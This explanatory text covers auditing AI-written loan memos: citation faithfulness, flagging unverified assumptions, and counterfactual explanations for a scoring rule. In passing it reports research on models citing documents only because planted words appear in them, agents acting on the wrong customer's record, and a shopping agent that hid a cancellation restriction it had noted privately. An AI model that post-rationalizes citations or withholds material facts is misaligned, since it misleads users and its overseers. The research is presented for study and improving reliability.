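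To choose the main evidence, SCEPTER drops a claim if another claim scores at least as high on all three scores and higher on at least one. This keeps a highly relevant case report alongside a less relevant but more rigorous trial. The final recommendations must rest on the remaining claims, and the system deletes any recommendation that it can't trace to a claim and a paper.

Bâra and Oprea ran SCEPTER on 150 student counselling cases. On average, a search returned 576 papers, of which SCEPTER kept 53. It extracted 69 claims from these, found 6 contradictory pairs, selected 7 claims as the main evidence and produced 3 recommendations. Five psychologists rated the results, giving an average of 4.9 out of 5 both for how well the evidence justified the recommendations and for how useful the contradictions were.

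The ratings are encouraging about the format, but they don't measure accuracy. Someone who likes a clear, well-referenced summary may rate it highly without noticing that a reference is wrong. The evaluation did not report citation recall or precision, or how often the extracted claims matched the abstracts. It also did not test whether the psychologists made better decisions with SCEPTER than without it.

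The contradiction detector also needs its own test. "Caffeine increases anxiety" and "cutting caffeine decreases anxiety" agree, but their labels conflict, so the rule could flag them as a contradiction. The number of contradictions found also depends on the relevance filter. In the caffeine case, SCEPTER found one contradictory pair with a loose filter and eight with a strict one, even though the strict filter kept fewer papers. A clinician who sees "one contradiction" should therefore not conclude that the literature is nearly unanimous.

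### Copied and outdated sources

When SCEPTER merges duplicate claims, it keeps the links to all their papers and treats a claim with five papers as stronger than a claim with one. This is reasonable if five teams ran five studies, but if one team ran a trial and four reviews repeated its result, the five papers provide only one piece of evidence. Bâra and Oprea themselves note that the same finding often appears in primary studies, reviews and textbooks.

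The signs of copying are identical figures, shared wording (including mistakes) and references that lead back to the same place. Copying also occurs in loan files. The £18,000 in debt payments may appear in the credit file, a broker's summary and an affordability report, and the memo could cite all three. If the broker and the report's author both took the figure from the credit file, an error there will appear three times and look like agreement. The memo should name the original source once and list the other documents as copies.

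An outdated record is harder to notice, because the citation passes all the earlier checks. If the credit file still lists a loan that the applicant has repaid, as in the earlier example, the claim "debt payments come to £18,000 a year (credit file)" matches the document but is wrong. The only visible sign is the gap between the date of the record and the date of the decision. The memo should print both dates, and the bank should set a maximum age for each type of document.

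### When a correct citation is unfaithful

Even a current, accurate and relevant document may have played no part in the recommendation. Suppose the applicant typed £40,000 into the application form, and the scoring rule took its income figure from there. The language model then found payslips in the file showing the same income and cited them. The score would still have been −1.5 if the payslips had shown £30,000 a year, but an officer who opens them will reasonably conclude that the bank scored verified income.

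Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal influence on the statement. The payslips don't meet the last condition. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same problem in assistants that answer from memory and then add a reference that happens to agree.

The risk depends partly on when the system looks for its sources. Some systems retrieve documents first and write the text and citations from them, while others write first and search for support afterwards. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, since they can't reflect how the model produced the text. Retrieving first at least allows the documents to shape the answer, and the developer can instruct the model to decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer.

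Searching for sources afterwards works on any text, including a paragraph the officer wrote, and gives each claim its own search. But a search for support will usually find something that looks like support. A bank can combine the two methods by having the model write from retrieved documents and then having a separate program search for passages that support or contradict each claim.

Retrieving first does not guarantee faithfulness, though. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to write from documents with citations. After the model answered a question, they copied a few words of its answer into a different document and asked again. The copied words added no evidence, so a model that cited documents for their content should have ignored them. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously considered that document relevant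 but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the document was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model and added a comparison in which they planted no words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

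Citations followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. Three models that other developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This is a real failure, but its frequency evidently varies a lot with the model and the material.

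In one version of the experiment, the planted words went into a document that the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited the altered document 79% to 90% of the time, but the comparison also showed that this high rate was misleading, because the model cited the same document every time without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of their main result, which is that once the words are in the document, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the documents provided. They did not check by hand how often this was the better explanation. Even so, the experiment shows that a citation may only indicate where certain words appear, and a reader who opens the document and finds them will feel reassured.

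### Removing or altering a source

The bank can test more directly whether a source influenced a recommendation by removing or altering the source, rerunning the whole system and comparing the results. Altering a figure is often better than deleting a document, because an incomplete file may by itself lead to a refusal.

Suppose someone changes the payslips in a test copy of the file to show £60,000 a year, and changes nothing else. If the system takes income from the payslips, the score becomes −1 + 4.8 − 1.8 − 1 = 1.0 and the recommendation changes to approval. If it takes income from the application form, the score stays at −1.5, and the memo's citation is unfaithful.

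The tester should look at the score as well as the recommendation. Deleting both late payments raises the score but not by enough to change the refusal, so a tester who looked only at the recommendation would wrongly conclude that the system had ignored the payments.

If a language model makes the recommendation itself, its answer may vary between runs on the same file. The tester needs to run the unaltered file several times to see how often the recommendation changes anyway. The misleading 79% to 90% above shows why this comparison is necessary.

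Redundant sources can hide a real dependence. Suppose the file contains payslips and bank statements that show the same salary, and the system takes the figure from whichever it finds. If either is removed, the system uses the other and the recommendation stays the same. It then looks as though neither document mattered, although the system depends entirely on having one of them. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their definition. They expect a change in a cited document to alter either the statement or how the model reaches it, which may mean using other evidence or its memory.

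The solution is to test facts rather than documents. The tester changes every mention of the applicant's income in the file to the same new figure and runs the system again. Changing only one mention would make the documents conflict, and the result would show how the system handles conflicts. Testing the removal of every combination of documents is rarely practical, since a file of ten has 1,023 combinations.

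It is harder to rule out that the model drew a fact from its training rather than from the source. Its training data is unlikely to include this applicant's salary, but may well include a published lending rule or a medical guideline. If the tester removes the guideline and the recommendation stays the same, the model may have ignored the guideline or may have used what it learned of it in training. Changing a threshold in the guideline is a clearer test, because a model that relies on the document should then apply the altered threshold.

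### Keeping kinds of evidence apart in CredWise

The officer may also need to know what kind of evidence supports a sentence. "Debt payments are too high" could mean that the payments lowered the score, that they break a rule in the bank's lending policy, or that similar borrowers have often defaulted. A fluent memo can blend these three kinds of evidence, but CredWise, the prototype Tiwari built for credit reviewers, keeps them separate.

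CredWise uses a statistical model to estimate the applicant's probability of default, then adjusts the estimate to match observed default rates more closely. It also computes attributions for the model's output. A search component retrieves sections of the lending policy and records where each came from. Another component, with read-only access to approved tables, answers numerical questions about the bank's loans, such as the average predicted risk. A routing component directs each request, sending questions about the rules to the policy search and questions about the reasons for a score to the model's attributions.

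The reviewer receives a package with the prediction, the attributions, the policy passages and the portfolio figures in separate fields, followed by a summary. A policy passage can't alter the predicted probability. Keeping the fields separate would help with the relative's guarantee, which the bank's score ignores but its lending policy might cover. The officer could see that the score and the policy conflict, which a single paragraph might hide. CredWise lets the reviewer decide which should prevail.

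Tiwari tested most of the components separately. Tiwari trained the statistical model on about 1.1 million loans issued between 2007 and 2016, then tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The model marked 22,091 of those as likely defaults, but only 5,749 (26%) defaulted. Clear provenance doesn't make a prediction accurate, and a reviewer who refused everyone the model marked would have turned away about three good borrowers for every bad one.

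The tests beyond the 28 policy questions were small. The routing component sent 43 of 45 requests to the right place, and all six database queries succeeded. Tiwari tested the complete package on a single applicant, with an estimated default probability of 61%, and checked that all the expected fields were present and correctly connected. He did not measure whether the sentences in the summary matched the evidence in the fields. No credit reviewers took part, so it is unknown whether keeping the evidence separate helps them catch a wrong recommendation.

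## Finding and flagging unverified assumptions

Sources let the loan officer check what the file contains. But the refusal also depends on assumptions the file does not establish, such as the applicant having no other income, and a memo can cite every document correctly without mentioning these assumptions. The bank has to find them, work out which ones could change the recommendation, and show those to the officer.

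### Where assumptions come from

"No other income" began as a box the applicant left blank on the form. The bank's software entered zero because the rule needs a number, and now nobody looking at the data can tell this zero from one the applicant typed.

Other assumptions come from people with an interest in the result. The applicant might write on the form that they have already repaid the loan that costs £10,000 a year. This may well be true, but they want the new loan, and a system that left the old one out of its calculation for this reason would be relying on an unverified claim. A lender that reported a disputed late payment also has an interest in the result.

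The bank infers the annual income of £40,000 by multiplying the total from three months' payslips by four. It also infers that the credit file belongs to this applicant, probably because the name and address match.

Applying the rule assumes that the applicant resembles the borrowers in the bank's past data. The rule takes off 0.5 for each late payment, presumably because late payers defaulted more often. If most of those borrowers had long credit histories and this applicant arrived in the country three years ago, two late payments may indicate a different risk of default. No document in the applicant's file can settle this, so the bank's analysts would have to check how well the rule has predicted repayment for similar borrowers.

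Finally, somebody chose to approve scores of 0 or more. With a cut-off of −1.5, the same score would have led to approval. Choosing a cut-off involves a value judgement about how many reliable borrowers the bank is willing to turn away to avoid one default. Evidence can show the effects of a cut-off but not that it is the right one, so the memo should state who set it and why.

A language model that reads only the applicant's file might find the blank box, the applicant's unsupported statement and the multiplied payslips, but it will not find the other two assumptions unless the people who built the scoring system write them down.

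### What intelligence analysts have to disclose

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets out ODNI's standards for American intelligence analysts, contains a good template for the memo. Analysts must distinguish between underlying information, assumptions and judgments. The directive defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions.

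The directive asks analysts to state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information, but they don't have to list everything they take for granted. They should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are signs that would change the judgment if detected.

The bank's memo states its assumption about other income but does none of the rest. A version that followed the directive might read:

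> We assumed the applicant has no other income, because they left that question blank. If they have another £12,000 a year, the system would recommend approval. Regular deposits from anyone other than the employer would suggest other income.

The officer now knows why the assumption is there, why it matters and where to look.

The directive also assigns fixed ranges to words for probability. For example, "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because the likelihood describes an event and the confidence describes the basis for the judgment. Someone writing a memo could easily confuse the two. "The applicant probably has no other income" is a claim about the applicant, while "we have low confidence in this because nobody has asked" is a claim about the bank's evidence.

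Analysts also use the key assumptions check, a technique in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, to find assumptions. IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)*, a community page that draws on a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, gives the steps. A group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions behind an analysis, criticises each one, sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and then revises the list. The outsiders are important because colleagues working on the same problem tend to take the same things for granted. A bank might invite someone from its complaints team, who would know how often applicants leave income off the form.

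It is unclear whether this sensible-sounding check makes analysts more accurate. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation. Its own pilot study used structured interviews with analysts and a qualitative assessment. Interviews can show whether analysts find a technique useful, but not whether those who use it are right more often. On that evidence, the check is a reasonable habit for a bank to adopt, but it has not been proven to improve accuracy.

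### Which assumption to check first

The officer may have time for only one check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both late payments are errors in the credit file, and a 20% chance that the applicant has a second income of £12,000 a year.

Correcting both late payments, as an earlier section showed, raises the score only to −0.5, so the system still recommends refusal. If the applicant has the second income, I rises to 52. The same debt payments of £18,000 are now 34.6% of income, so:

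s = −1 + 4.16 − 2.08 − 1 = 0.08

The system recommends approval. To rank the assumptions, the bank can multiply the chance that each is wrong by 1 if the error would reverse the recommendation and by 0 if it would not. Here are these two with two more, using invented probabilities:

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Score if it is wrong | Chance that a check reverses the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
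| The applicant has no second income of £12,000 | 20% | 0.08 | 20% |
| The loan costing £10,000 a year is still running | 3% | 0.0 | 3% |
| Both late payments are genuine | 5% | −0.5 | 0% |
| Pay is steady (if not, income is £36,000) | 10% | −2.1 | 0% |

The officer should ask about other income first and the repaid loan second, although an error about the loan is less likely than one in the late payments or the pay. The order would be different if the system had recommended approval, because the officer would need to look for mistakes whose correction would lower the score.

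The bank should take the probabilities from its own records where it can. If staff have asked 500 applicants who left the box blank, and 100 turned out to have enough other income to matter, 20% is a fair estimate. In this case, "enough" is about £11,300 a year, and the next section explains the calculation. A language model can also produce a percentage, but the officer has no reason to rely on it unless someone has compared the model's past estimates with what checks later found.

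Checking assumptions one at a time can miss combinations that would change the recommendation. A second income of £5,000 alone would raise the score only to −0.8. If both late payments were also errors, the score would be 0.2 and the system would recommend approval. The bank can test pairs by rerunning the rule, and ten assumptions make only 45 pairs.

This ranking also holds the rule and its cut-off fixed. If the bank moved the cut-off to −0.5, the two late payments would become worth checking, since removing them would be enough for approval. The ranking also can't account for the relative's guarantee from the earlier example, so the officer still needs to ask what the score leaves out.

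### Labelling each claim

The bank can make assumptions easier to find by giving every claim in the memo a status:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant earned about £10,000 from January to March | Verified | Three payslips |
| The applicant has repaid the loan costing £10,000 a year | Reported | The applicant's statement on the form |
| The applicant's salary is £40,000 a year | Inferred | Payslips multiplied by four, if pay is steady |
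| The applicant has no other income | Assumed | Nothing; the box was blank |

Here, a claim is "verified" if a document from someone other than the applicant supports it, and "reported" if someone has stated it but nobody has confirmed it.

A claim that depends on others should take the weakest status among them. The memo's figure of 45% for debt payments should be marked "assumed", even though it comes from dividing two figures in the file, because the division uses total income and so depends on the applicant having no other income. Without this rule, a system would flag the assumption once and then present everything calculated from it as fact.

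After labeling its assumptions, a system still needs a rule for what it may do next. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent acting on a user's behalf may act only if each claim behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has disclosed it while the action can still be undone. A memo to the loan officer can meet the last condition because a recommendation is not yet a decision. A system that refused applicants automatically could rely on disclosure much less, and would usually need to look for evidence or ask.

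### Searching for missing premises

Finding some assumptions doesn't require a language model. The scoring rule has three inputs, and the bank's software can record where each value came from and which blanks it filled with a default.

Marking the gap in the file also helps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could detect text that someone had removed from a document. They did poorly, and fewer omissions made the task harder. Performance improved substantially when the researchers put a placeholder where the text had been. So the file should include the line "Other income: not answered" rather than leave out other income entirely. Without such a line, a file with one gap may be the hardest kind to check, and such files are probably common.

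To find assumptions outside the input fields, the bank can ask a second model what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. The second model should get the claims and the conclusion but not the first model's reasoning, which might bias its answer. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a useful reply format, with a yes or no on whether anything is missing, followed by a list of individual missing facts. Each item should be as specific as "income from sources other than the employer", rather than "more financial information".

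*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a way to identify which stated premises matter. A program removes one sentence from a problem and prompts a language model to report whether it can still solve the problem. If the answer is no, the program labels the sentence essential, and otherwise redundant. The program considers only sentences that contain a digit, which is reasonable for arithmetic problems, but in the bank's memo it would skip "We assumed the applicant has no other income". It also can't remove an unwritten premise, so it complements the second model's search but can't replace it.

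The system then compares each premise with the sources. The evaluation prompt in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) instructs a model to check every assumption an agent made for clear evidence in the user's request and the agent's working record. For the bank, a search of the file may find a passage that supports the premise, a passage that contradicts it, or nothing on it. If the search finds nothing, the memo should label the premise as an unverified assumption.

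A model can do this sort of checking fairly well on short, well-defined problems. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed or altered a premise in solvable problems, then used a language model to confirm that the results no longer had a definite answer. On 556 problems labelled by human experts, the model's labels matched the experts' in 93% of cases. It found 91% of the unanswerable problems, and 94% of those it labelled unanswerable really were. These were short logic and maths problems, so a bank shouldn't expect the same rate on a 40-page loan file.

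### Whether models notice without being asked

Models do much worse when nobody tells them to look for a gap. Tong and colleagues also built a benchmark of 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. One problem gives a student's total score in a ten-question contest and asks how many answers were right, but omits the points for right and wrong answers. A response scores 0 if it invents the missing information without saying so, and 25 if it states an assumption and answers anyway. It scores 50 for declining to answer, 75 for answering in terms of the unknown quantity, and 100 for asking for the missing information.

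OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 20, and the other models averaged between 4 and 12. All of them would have scored higher if they had always stated an assumption before answering. GPT-5 also judged the answers, but human experts who checked a sample of the labels it gave its own answers agreed with about 98% of them.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and training can change this behaviour. When Tong and colleagues rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for asking questions or answering conditionally, its score reached 52, compared with 9 after training that rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy on ordinary school maths problems was about two percentage points lower. The training rewarded the same categories that the benchmark scores, so the result probably overstates the improvement.

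The scale ranks asking above a conditional answer, but a conditional answer may be just as good for the officer's memo. "Refuse, unless there is at least £11,300 of other income" gives the officer the recommendation and the question to ask.

AI agents show the same weakness on longer research tasks. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time period, the population or a technical term from research questions, then gave the questions to three research agents. When all such details were removed, GPT-5.4 with search tools showed no sign of noticing in 55% to 74% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and asked for clarification in 13% to 18%. In one case, the mention of tonsillectomy was removed from a question about treating bleeding after the operation, and another agent wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs.

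On the two sets of questions where Wen and colleagues could check citations, GPT-5.4's scores for meeting the user's original needs fell by 26% and 45%, but the share of its citations that supported their claims barely changed, from 71% to 69%. A memo that answered the wrong question would therefore pass the citation checks in the previous section.

One explanation is that models can recognise a gap but do not act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether questions were ambiguous. Most identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the same models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Adding retrieved documents made the models ask even less, which is worrying for a memo writer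 that has to work from documents.

Similarly, Du and Hu (2026) found in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* that, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, a simple pattern of internal activity distinguished impossible maths and coding questions from answerable ones before the model began to write. That pattern was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, so the models often answered the impossible questions anyway.

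If this explanation is right, the bank should ask about missing premises in a separate step. But asking doesn't always work, especially for false premises, where a question assumes something untrue. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 real questions from an online forum, half of which contained a false premise. The confidence of five models' answers hardly distinguished the two halves, scoring 0.50 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking outright about the premises helped little. One small model rated sound questions 0.93 on average and questions with false premises 0.84.

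Results on false premises also vary a lot between models. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. The rate was 43 percentage points lower for a comparable Gemma model and 56 points lower for a Llama model. *MultiHoax* (2025) says that recent models handle simple false premises easily, so useful tests need subtler ones. More reasoning does not reliably help. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they should not answer.

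Much newer models do better when something indicates that information is missing. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to do tasks such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. In one version, the search showed only one reservation but gave a count of two. Thirty-six earlier agents acted on the visible reservation in 54% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the second reservation every time and never acted without asking.

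When the search returned the first match with no count, the same three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. When the search result also noted that other reservations might match, they acted in 3% to 14% of runs. With the same warning in the search tool's description instead, they acted in 38% to 81%.

The bank could make the same mistake with credit files. If its search returns the first person with the applicant's name and postcode, the memo may accurately cite someone else's late payments. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar case by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. This stopped when the search withheld records until the user gave a matching street address,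 and agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode. For credit files, the bank could require a matching date of birth and previous address.

A model may identify a gap and still leave it out of its reply. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shopping agent that recorded an important restriction on cancelling an order in its private reasoning, but asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning it, and the customer agreed. In a comparable run where the agent mentioned the restriction, the customer decided not to cancel. The bank should therefore make the list of assumptions a required field in the memo and compare it with the model's working notes where those are available.

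### How flagging goes wrong

A bank that worries about missed assumptions may flag too many claims. If a memo has 20 claims, two of them unsupported, a checker that finds both but also flags a third of the 18 sound claims will produce eight flags, six of them false. Most of Su and Cardie's models had this tendency, as they were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of premises also makes models worse at answering questions in general. A later section covers how officers react to long lists of warnings, but they have good reason to stop reading a list that is mostly wrong.

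Telling the model to be more careful may not help. Zhao and colleagues instructed agents to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search returned only the first match, this made the agents more cautious by about the same amount whether there was one reservation or two. The bank will do better to rank the flags by what they could change, show the officer the top two or three, and put the rest in an appendix.

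A short list of assumptions can also be useless if correcting them wouldn't change the decision. For example, a memo might flag the assumptions that the payslips are genuine and that the credit file records late payments correctly. If the payslips were forged to inflate the applicant's income, the case for refusal would be stronger, and correcting the late payments wouldn't reverse the refusal on its own. The memo would look careful but omit the assumption about other income, which is the only one worth a phone call to check.

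Counting flags won't reveal this failure, so the bank needs to plant gaps and see whether the system finds them. Staff can take old files in which the applicant's other income was large enough to change the result, blank out the answer about other income, and run the system again. They should then measure the share of these decisive gaps that the memo flags. They should also include complete files to count false alarms.

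Marking a claim "verified" because a second model agreed with it is misleading. If both models read the same file, in which the box for other income is blank, both may well conclude that there is no other income, and their agreement adds no evidence. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this point for agents. If everything an agent can read is the same whether there is one matching record or two, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking its first question. Similarly, if an applicant's file would be identical with or without a rental flat, no model can tell from the file whether the applicant has one, however capable the model is and however many others agree with it.

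A second model can still suggest premises to check, and a disagreement between models is a good reason to look more closely. But only new evidence should improve a claim's status. If the applicant tells the officer on the phone that they collect £12,000 a year in rent, the memo should record a second income as "reported". That status should change to "verified" only when somebody has seen the rent payments in the bank statements.

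## Computing counterfactual conditions for a scoring model

The officer's question about other income was worth asking because an extra £11,300 a year would change the recommendation. To find this figure, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's inputs that makes the scoring model recommend approval. This is easy with the bank's simple rule, but the obvious way to calculate the required income gives £58,750, which is more than £7,000 too high.

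### The nearest input with the desired output

Write x for the applicant's actual inputs, which are an income of 40 (in thousands of pounds), debt payments of 45% and 2 late payments. A counterfactual is another set of inputs, x′, for which the model f gives the desired output y′. An income of £1 million would do, but it would tell the officer very little, so the program looks for the x′ nearest to x. Wachter and colleagues set the problem out as

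arg min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant. The number λ sets how much the first distance counts relative to the second. The program chooses a value of λ and finds the best x′. If the output is still too far from y′, it raises λ and tries again. The program adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit the data.

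Income and late payments have different units, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £28,000, £40,000, £52,000 and £90,000. The median is £40,000, and the incomes differ from it by £20,000, £12,000, £0, £12,000 and £50,000. The median of those differences, £12,000, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD would be the same if the top earner made £900,000, but the standard deviation would be far larger.

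Wachter and colleagues first ran the search without this scaling, on the network from an earlier section that predicted law students' grades. They measured distance by adding up the squared changes in raw units. Grade averages are much smaller numbers than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, although none of the five students they list had more than 3.7. With the MAD distance, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

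Adding absolute rather than squared changes also keeps the answer short. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so the search spreads the change across many inputs. For our applicant, a search using squared changes would alter all three inputs and propose about one and a half late payments. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with race, which their data coded as 0 or 1 but their search set to values such as −0.3. They fixed it by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the nearer result.

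### Distances in the loan case

Suppose the deviations among the bank's applicants are £12,000 for income, 10 percentage points for debt payments and 1 for late payments.

| What changes | What approval requires | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £58,750, with debt payments still at 45% | 18.75/12 = 1.56 |
| Debt payments | 20% of income, or £8,000 a year | 25/10 = 2.5 |
| Late payments | Not possible: with none, the score is −0.5 | None |
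| Late payments and debt payments | No late payments and debt payments of about 36.7% | 2/1 + 8.3/10 = 2.83 |

The nearest counterfactual changes income alone. Moving income by one deviation adds 0.96 points to the score, compared with 0.6 for debt payments and 0.5 for late payments. Because the score and the distance are both plain sums, the distance is shortest when the whole change is made to the input that adds the most points per unit of distance.

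Which change is nearest depends on the other applicants as well as this one. If the bank's applicants had more similar incomes, with a deviation below £7,500, the change in debt payments would be nearest, even with the same rule and the same applicant file. An officer should therefore not read "nearest" as "most important". Wachter and colleagues call their distance measure a sensible first choice that designers should refine for each subject and task.

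### Ways to search

Wachter and colleagues use gradient search. At each step, the program computes which small change to the inputs would reduce the objective fastest, makes that change and repeats. The search can get stuck where every small change makes the objective worse, even though a better answer exists elsewhere, so they start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The method needs a model whose output varies smoothly, which rules out decision trees because their output changes in jumps and provides no usable gradient.

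For a linear rule like the bank's, mixed-integer programming is a better choice. The program minimises the distance while requiring s to be at least 0 and late payments to be a whole number from 0 to 2. A solver can then prove that no nearer answer exists, which gradient search can't do.

A program can also search real cases for the nearest applicant whom the system would approve. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) used a similar search over every possible CV in an artificial dataset. A search of real records always returns a combination of inputs that somebody has had, but this is seldom the smallest change needed for approval. The bank's nearest approved applicant might earn £55,000, spend 38% of it on debts and have one late payment. That applicant is 2.95 away, and since all three inputs differ, the officer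 can't tell which differences mattered.

A further step can bring the counterfactual closer to the original input. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a tool called CFNOW that first finds any input that changes the output and then refines it, and presents this as a single method for tables, images and text. Starting from the approved applicant above, a program could put the second late payment back, lower the income to £53,500 and still get an approval, which reduces the distance to about 1.8.

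One answer may be no help to the person who reads it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built DiCE, which searches for several at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

Here c₁ to cₖ are the k answers, yloss penalises an answer that misses the desired output y, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight nearness and variety. K is a table of similarities between the answers, with entries 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two answers, its determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity. On the bank's distances, incomes of £58,750 and £60,000 are only 0.10 apart, so the determinant is about 0.18. An income of £58,750 and debt payments of 20% are 4.06 apart, so the determinant is 0.96. The search therefore favours offering one change to income and one to debts over offering two similar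 incomes.

Mothilal and colleagues chose their penalty so that the search would not keep pushing the model's output further once the decision had changed. But the decision changes when the raw output crosses 0, and the penalty reaches zero only when that output reaches 1. If the bank's score were that raw output, DiCE could report an income of £71,250 when £58,750 was enough. Anyone who puts such a figure in a memo should first check whether it is the threshold or a point beyond it.

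### Sets of inputs that drive the decision together

The methods so far calculate how far the inputs would have to move to change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead look for inputs whose absence would have changed it. They simulate absence by replacing an input with a standard value, such as the average. They define an explanation as a set of inputs that is causal, meaning that replacing all of them changes the decision, and irreducible, meaning that replacing only some of them does not.

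Suppose the bank's standard values are an income of £50,000, debt payments of 30% and no late payments.

| Inputs replaced | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.7 | Refuse |
| Debt payments | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Late payments | −0.5 | Refuse |
| Income and debt payments | 0.2 | Approve |
| Income and late payments | 0.3 | Approve |
| Debt payments and late payments | 0.4 | Approve |
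| All three | 1.2 | Approve |

The refusal has three explanations, one for each pair of inputs. Replacing all three inputs also changes the recommendation, but replacing any two is enough, so the full set is reducible. The memo to the officer could truthfully attribute the refusal to low income and high debts, or to high debts and late payment.

Their search starts by replacing each input one at a time. It then takes the set that brought the score closest to a different decision and tries adding each remaining input. When a set changes the decision, the program checks whether a smaller part of it is enough, records the result and ignores larger sets that contain that result. A designer can also assign a penalty to changing each input and rank sets by the change in score per unit of penalty. In their example, a system warns a man of a high heart attack risk. An infinite penalty on changing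 sex steers the search away from "if you were not male" and towards several modest changes of habit.

The number of input sets to check roughly doubles with each added input. A computer can easily check the 4,095 sets that 12 inputs produce, but with hundreds of inputs it can't check every set and may miss some explanations.

The explanation also depends on the standard values. If the bank used £60,000 for income, replacing income alone would produce an approval, so low income would be an explanation by itself. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried two kinds of standard value on real loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. One refused applicant had one more open credit line than the average borrower, which looked like evidence against them, but one fewer than similar applicants whom the system would approve. The average may suit an investor deciding whether to fund the loan,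 while a comparison with similar applicants may suit the borrower better.

### Why importance weights do not explain decisions

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use the same framework to argue that attributions, which they call importance weights, do not explain decisions. They test SHAP, a popular method that adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each one. Take three yes-or-no inputs A, B and C, all equal to 1, and the score

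A + B + 10AC + 10BC

with a positive decision whenever the score is at least 1. The score is 22, and SHAP gives C a weight of 10 and A and B a weight of 6 each. Yet C can never affect the decision. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 without C, and if neither is present, C adds nothing. The most important input for the score is therefore irrelevant to the decision.

One response is to compute the weights for the decision itself, which correctly gives A and B weights of 0.5 each and C a weight of 0. But a rule that needs both A and B to reach a positive decision produces the same weights. Removing either input changes the decision under that rule, whereas changing it under the original rule requires removing both. The researchers even construct a third rule with the same weights in which removing C alone changes the decision.

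They found the same problem in a simulated lender that used 12 inputs from the Lending Club data and refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. SHAP ranked loan size first for all four refusals they examined. One of those refusals had 6 counterfactual explanations and another had 15, but the two shared only one, that the loan was too large.

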